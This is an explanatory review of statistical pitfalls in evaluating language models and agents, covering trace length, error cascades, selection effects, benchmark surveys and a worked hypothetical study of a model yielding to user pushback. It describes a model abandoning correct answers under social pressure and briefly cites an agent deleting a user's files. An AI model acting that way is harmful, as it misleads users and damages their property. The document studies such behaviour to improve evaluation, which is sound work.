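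Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, compared traces written for the same question. Ten models each answered about 500 mathematics and science questions 16 times, and the researchers subtracted each question's average from both length and correctness. For most models, shorter traces were still more accurate, especially on the harder mathematics questions. The difficulty of the questions therefore does not explain the whole pattern. (For most models, the researchers mixed four settings of the randomness in word choice, which could affect both length and accuracy.)

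Even on a single question, a trace may be long because the model made an error. A model that makes a mistake writes more as it tries to recover, so its long traces will contain more errors even if length itself does no harm. Feng and colleagues also generated 64 answers per question and picked the one with the shortest trace, which improved accuracy for most models. Because they chose among finished traces, this result shows only that length predicts correctness, though they call it causal evidence.

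*To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compares lengths within a question. On questions that a model sometimes solves, accuracy was highest near the average length of the correct traces and lower on both sides. The paper's measure tends to create such a peak even if length is unrelated to correctness, because it expresses each length as a distance from the average of the correct traces, in units of their standard deviation. If a question has only two correct traces, both must lie within one unit of that average, whatever their lengths, while wrong ones can lie anywhere. Using the average and standard deviation of all the traces for a question would avoid this.

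A better test is to vary the length of the reasoning experimentally. Feng and colleagues describe studies that add the word "wait" to a model's reasoning to make it continue. Early studies reported gains, but later ones found that adding the word repeatedly eventually lowered accuracy. Another study suppressed the word and got shorter traces with no loss of accuracy. These results suggest that forcing a model to keep reasoning can lower its accuracy and that some ordinary reasoning is unnecessary, but they do not show that the extra length of ordinary traces causes errors.

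Abandoned attempts in a reasoning trace may hurt accuracy more than the trace's length does. Feng and colleagues took 240 traces that ended in a wrong answer, cut each one off after an abandoned line of reasoning, and had the model continue from there, with and without the abandoned part. Deleting the first abandoned attempt raised DeepSeek-R1's success rate from 20.9% to 29.4%. Some of this gain may be a selection effect, because discarding more of a failed trace should bring the model closer to its usual success rate, whatever the discarded text contains. Deleting an equally long stretch of ordinary reasoning would show how much of the gain comes from selection.

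### What follows an error

Suppose an agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) has a 10% chance of an error at each of 20 steps, regardless of what happened before. An analyst computes the error rate just after an error in each transcript and averages the results. Miller and Sanjurjo's formula, with errors in place of hits, gives the expected average:

(20/19) × [0.1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)/20] ÷ [1 − 0.9¹⁹] = 0.068

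The average error rate is 6.8% after an error and 10.5% after a correct step. The agent seems more careful after a mistake, although its underlying error rate never changes.

Pooling the steps from many such transcripts brings the figure back to 10% but, as with basketball players of unequal skill, it misleads if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose that half of the transcripts come from tasks with a 5% error rate and half from tasks with a 35% rate. The overall rate is 20%. Seven eighths of the errors happen on the hard tasks, so the pooled rate after an error is

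7/8 × 35% + 1/8 × 5% = 31%

After a correct step, the error rate is 17%, so an error now seems to make another error more likely. If the analyst instead averages the per-transcript rates, the two artifacts almost cancel, giving 20.6% after an error and 21.1% after a correct step.

A permutation test within each transcript deals with both artifacts, but it cannot distinguish an agent whose errors cause further errors from one that reaches a hard part of the task, since both produce clusters of errors.

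Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, collect several results that fit the idea that one error makes another more likely. In one, a coding agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Edits that have failed once are probably harder than average, and Wang and colleagues note that difficulty may explain part of such gaps. In another result, with the task and the model held fixed, a tool call that departed from the usual path was associated with a 22.7-point higher chance that the next call would too. This is better evidence, although the sensible next call after a departure may also be off the usual path.

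Mixing easier and harder types of error in one statistic can make an agent appear to learn. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents that had already recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type and 47.5% of later errors of a different type. It concludes that the earlier experience helps with errors of the same type. An agent that learns nothing could produce almost the same figures. Suppose two types of error are equally common, and the agent always recovers from 90% of one and 30% of the other. Three quarters of the errors it recovers from will be of the easier type. After a recovery, it will therefore recover from 75% of later errors of the same type (0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 30%) and 45% of later errors of the other type (0.75 × 30% + 0.25 × 90%).

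Mixing easy and hard tasks can also make an agent seem to become more reliable as it works. In the earlier example, the tasks had error rates of 5% and 35%. If one error ends the run, the failure rate falls from 20% at the first step to 5.7% at the eleventh, because nearly all the runs still going by then are on easy tasks. Ord (2026) concluded from agents' success on tasks of different lengths that their failure rate declines within a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates could also produce the curves behind this conclusion.

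Zhao then had the model Qwen3-8B carry out chains of 24 and 48 small calculations, with the same first 24 in both. The model got those 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. The difference arose mostly because the long version came with longer lists of numbers to look up. Success rates on tasks of different lengths are therefore not enough to show how reliability changes within a task.

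Reliability fell within the long version. If each problem had a constant failure rate, its chance of success over 48 steps would be the square of its chance over 24. The actual success rate was about 50 percentage points lower than this predicts. Mixing cannot explain the shortfall, because Zhao's calculation compares runs of the same problem. Earlier wrong results cannot explain it either, because the calculation counts only the first error in each run.

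### Planting the errors

An experimenter can test whether errors cause further errors by choosing where they occur. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and then named one word per turn. The model had to add that word's number to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. The researchers judged each turn by whether the model had added the right number to its previous total, so one mistake did not make every later turn wrong. Even so, accuracy per turn declined as the task went on.

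Sinha and colleagues then wrote the model's earlier answers themselves, with a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Because they decided which histories contained errors and always measured at the same turn, neither a mix of easy and hard tasks nor length can explain a difference in accuracy between histories. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect with a flawless history, but their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Smaller models lost some accuracy even with a flawless history, which is a separate effect of length.

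Earlier errors therefore did lead to later ones in these models. But Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This exception may not extend to harder tasks. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) placed failed attempts in the context of 11 models on eight reasoning tasks, and performance dropped by 10–20%. The new errors were similar in structure to those in the failed attempts.

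The evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' notes on failed runs and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the test, resembled this effect. They did not count how often agents repeated mistakes in runs that succeeded, so it is unclear whether the repetition caused the failures.

Wang and colleagues' study has the same limitation. They had an AI model annotate 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them the transcript contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. This last result was almost inevitable, because a run in which the agent fixed its error would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. Successful runs might contain just as much ignored evidence and many successful repairs.

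Even when an earlier error does harm, deleting it from an agent's record may not help. In a text-only task, the error exists only in the history, but an agent that works on files or websites also changes them, and those changes remain after the deletion. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers removed a failed step from the record and let the agent try again. Of the approaches they compared, this one led agents to repeat the failed call most often and did not increase their success rate.

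## How common these errors are and which checks catch them

Disputed studies cannot show how common faulty analyses are, because critics mostly re-examine findings they already doubt. Surveys of published papers are a better guide, although they usually count missing statistics rather than wrong conclusions.

### What the surveys counted

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced a new test for language models. They were selected from 46,114 articles at six leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, using keyword searches, screening by an AI model and manual checks. Only 16.0% of the 445 articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About half (53.4%) gave evidence that their test measures what it is supposed to measure, and 12.3% drew all their questions from readily available data.

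These counts are approximate. When a second expert reviewed 46 of the articles, average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out tests that companies publish without going through a conference.

As *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out, papers outside the 16% may still have reported real differences. On 1,000 questions, a gap of 30 points between two models needs no formal test, but a gap of 2 points does. Reporting uncertainty also doesn't guarantee that a finding is sound. A paper could count towards the 16% by giving only the spread between repeated runs, which leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

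Tests on scores from AI judges need particular care. Bean and colleagues found such judges in 17.1% of the benchmarks. Researchers often check that a judge agrees with human raters, then analyse its scores as if people had given them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Arawjo used simulations to show that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a judge can agree closely with people and still have a small bias, for example towards longer answers. Random error in the scores tends to hide such a bias, so the bias is more likely to reach statistical significance when the judge is more consistent. Arawjo recommends having people score a small sample, using it to estimate the judge's bias, and correcting the results.

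The use of statistical inference may also be declining. *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (Garces Arias, Blocher and colleagues, 2025) reports that 32.6% of preprints on text generation used it in 2022 and 28.0% in 2024, but does not test this decline for significance. If the preprints were a random sample, a drop of 4.6 points would need about 765 papers in each year to be significant.

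Repeating experiments gives more direct evidence of false findings. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) retested five claims about prompts. Four were that a certain kind of prompt, such as one asking the model to think step by step, improves its answers. The fifth was that models give worse answers to users who seem poorly educated. With six models and 750 questions, nearly all the differences were too small to be statistically significant. Step-by-step prompts produced an average gain of zero, whereas an earlier study had found about 36%. Answers to "very educated" and "very uneducated" users differed in accuracy by only 0.1 points on average.

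This does not prove the original findings false. Vaugrante and colleagues suggest that newer models may reason step by step without a special prompt. Many of their individual comparisons also had little statistical power. On one set of 150 questions, for example, Llama 3-70B got 13 more right with the step-by-step prompt, a gain of 8.67 points, but the p-value was 0.14. The published figures match a test that treats the two runs as separate sets of questions. If the prompt had corrected 20 answers and made 7 correct ones wrong, a test that paired the two answers to each question would have given a p-value of about 0.02. The average over all models and questions is much stronger evidence, and it rules out a general gain of 36% for these models and tasks.

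### Whether the errors lean one way

Wrong answer keys, unsolvable puzzles and questions chosen because models fail them make models look worse than they are. Other faults, such as contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training, make models look better. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites Balloccu and colleagues' audit of 255 studies, which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million test samples to the models within a year. The audit does not show how many of these samples companies used for training, or how much scores rose as a result.

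Both kinds of fault can affect the same test, and whether the resulting score is too high or too low depends on the model's true accuracy. Suppose a model has memorised the keyed answers to 20% of the questions, and 5% of the remaining answers in the key are wrong. If its true accuracy is 60%, it will score about 66% (20 + 80 × 0.95 × 0.60). If its true accuracy is 95%, it will score about 92%.

Reporting only the best of many prompts also makes a method look better than it is. EmotionPrompt, one of the methods that Vaugrante and colleagues retested, adds sentences such as "This is very important to my career" to a question. Its inventors reported a relative improvement of 115%, based on the best of 11 such sentences. Vaugrante and colleagues used the same published results but counted all 11 sentences, and calculated an average gain of 4.42% on one group of tasks and 2.58% on all tasks.

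Chance alone can make one prompt seem better than others. If a model has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly whatever the prompt, the best of 11 prompts will score about 77% on average and the worst about 63%. A researcher may report the best score to show an improvement, or the worst to show that the model is fragile.

Research on failures also involves selection. According to *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), this research typically begins with simple tests that reveal glaring failures, followed by larger evaluations. The larger evaluations correct for failures that first appeared by chance, but only if they use new answers and do not select for failure again.

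A finding can also be right about the model tested but wrong about AI in general. Gringras and Salahshoor used an AI model to classify 18,574 papers, nearly all from 2022 to early 2026, that tested language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" as a category. The median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best one then available on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. This is about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But most papers do not report when they ran their tests, so Gringras and Salahshoor usually had to assume a date. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points.

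If critical papers relied on older models than favourable ones did, the literature would be too pessimistic. Gringras and Salahshoor tested for this difference and did not find enough evidence of it. They also caution that a result from an older model may still hold, since a newer model might fail the same test.

None of these surveys counts both kinds of fault in the same papers, so they cannot show which is more common. The direction of the error probably depends on what the researchers hope to find, since high scores help those who promote a new method and low scores help those who report a weakness.

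### Six checks and an invented study

Six checks catch most of these artifacts, whether they flatter a model or make it look worse, but each has gaps.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Write down the norm | Reasonable answers scored as errors | A norm that is sound but has little to do with real use |
| Run a null simulation | Biased measures and estimators | A wrong idea of how a faultless model behaves |
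| Fix the selection rule in advance | Cases picked for their results, and regression to the mean | A source of questions that is already skewed |
| Compute the detectable effect | Small samples that miss real faults or exaggerate them | Any bias, which a larger sample only measures more precisely |
| Add a matched control | Effects of difficulty, length or repetition | Any other difference between the two conditions |
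| Report all models and prompts | The best or worst result presented as typical | Prompts nobody tried and studies nobody published |

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model gives in to social pressure. She asks it 200 factual questions, and it answers 140 correctly. After each correct answer she replies, "I don't think that's right. Please answer again." The model then gets 35 of the 140 wrong, so she plans to report that it abandons a quarter of its correct answers under pressure.

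The analyst first has to write down what a faultless model would do. People object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, so a model that reconsiders after an objection may be acting sensibly. She therefore tells the model in the prompt that the same message follows every answer. The objection then carries no information, and a faultless model should do as well after it as after a neutral request. This makes her results weaker evidence about ordinary conversations, where objections do carry information.

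Next she simulates a model that ignores the objection and draws each answer afresh. To set its accuracy, she asks the real model every question many times in separate conversations. Suppose the real model has a 95% chance of being right on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half. The simulated model then gets 70% right the first time, like the real one. It is right both times on 55.25% of the questions (the average of 0.95² and 0.45²), so it loses 21% of its right answers (1 − 0.5525/0.70) without any pressure. With only 140 answers, chance could easily turn 21% into 25%. But the simulation may overstate how many answers the real model would lose without an objection, because the real model can see its first answer and might simply have repeated it.

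The simulated loss arises because the researcher kept only questions the model had just answered correctly, some of them by luck. For the main study, she decides in advance to use new questions and compare accuracy over all of them. She also decides in advance how to score refusals and unreadable replies, so she cannot later choose the rule that suits her theory.

She wants to be able to detect a loss of 5 percentage points. Each question will appear once with the objection and once with a neutral message, and she expects the two results to differ on about 20% of the questions. The standard error of the difference is then about √(0.20/n). For an 80% chance of a significant result, the true loss must be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 to reach the threshold and 0.84 to clear it 80% of the time). With 200 questions that is 8.9 points, so she would probably miss a 5-point loss, and she needs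 about 630 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting one.

*A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) recommends doing this calculation before a study begins, based on the smallest difference that would matter clinically. It notes that a shortage of cases, time or money can limit the sample size. When the sample has to be small, the method for computing intervals matters more. The primer describes bootstrapping, which resamples the data many times, as a common choice, but Arawjo warns against it for tests with fewer than 100 items, based on his simulations.

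The matched control uses the neutral message "Thank you for that answer. Please answer again.", which is as long as the objection and also asks for a second answer. In the main study, the model gets 69% right after the neutral message and 61% after the objection, a loss of 8 points (95% interval about 4.6 to 11.4). The model does give in to pressure, but the net loss is about one right answer in nine rather than one in four.

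Finally, she tries five wordings of the objection on four models and publishes all 20 results. With 20 tests, at least one could easily be significant by chance, so she corrects for the number of tests. The full set of results also shows how far the finding depends on one wording or one model. In Długosz and colleagues' reanalysis of the altered mathematics questions, eight models showed significant declines, but for five of them the decline was no longer significant with any of four alternative prompts. The choice of judge can matter as much. When Liu and colleagues compared answers to patients with different writing styles, the medical advice differed significantly according to every judge except Llama.

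None of the six checks reliably catches a wrong answer key, so she also needs a blind audit of a sample of the answers.

### When a warning should not wait

These demands can delay warnings about real faults. If a model does change its answers under pressure, people may rely on it for months while the researcher collects more data, and a company that dislikes the finding can keep asking for more controls.

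Some of the checks are quick. Writing down the norm and the selection rule may take an afternoon, and a null simulation perhaps a day. Larger samples and human review take longer. Warning that something *can* happen requires less evidence than estimating how often it happens. For example, a single verified record of an agent deleting a user's files is enough to warn that it can.

A study of error rates can miss a real fault as well as raise a false alarm, and its power is the chance that it will detect a fault of a given size. With 200 questions and the usual 5% threshold for false alarms, a researcher would detect a 5-point loss only about 35% of the time. If missing the fault would do more harm than a false alarm, she can raise the threshold to 20%, which increases her chance of detecting the loss to about 62%. She can then publish a provisional warning, state the threshold she used and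 continue with the larger study.

Power also matters when a test finds nothing. A company that presents a non-significant result as evidence of safety should state the smallest fault its test had a good chance of detecting.
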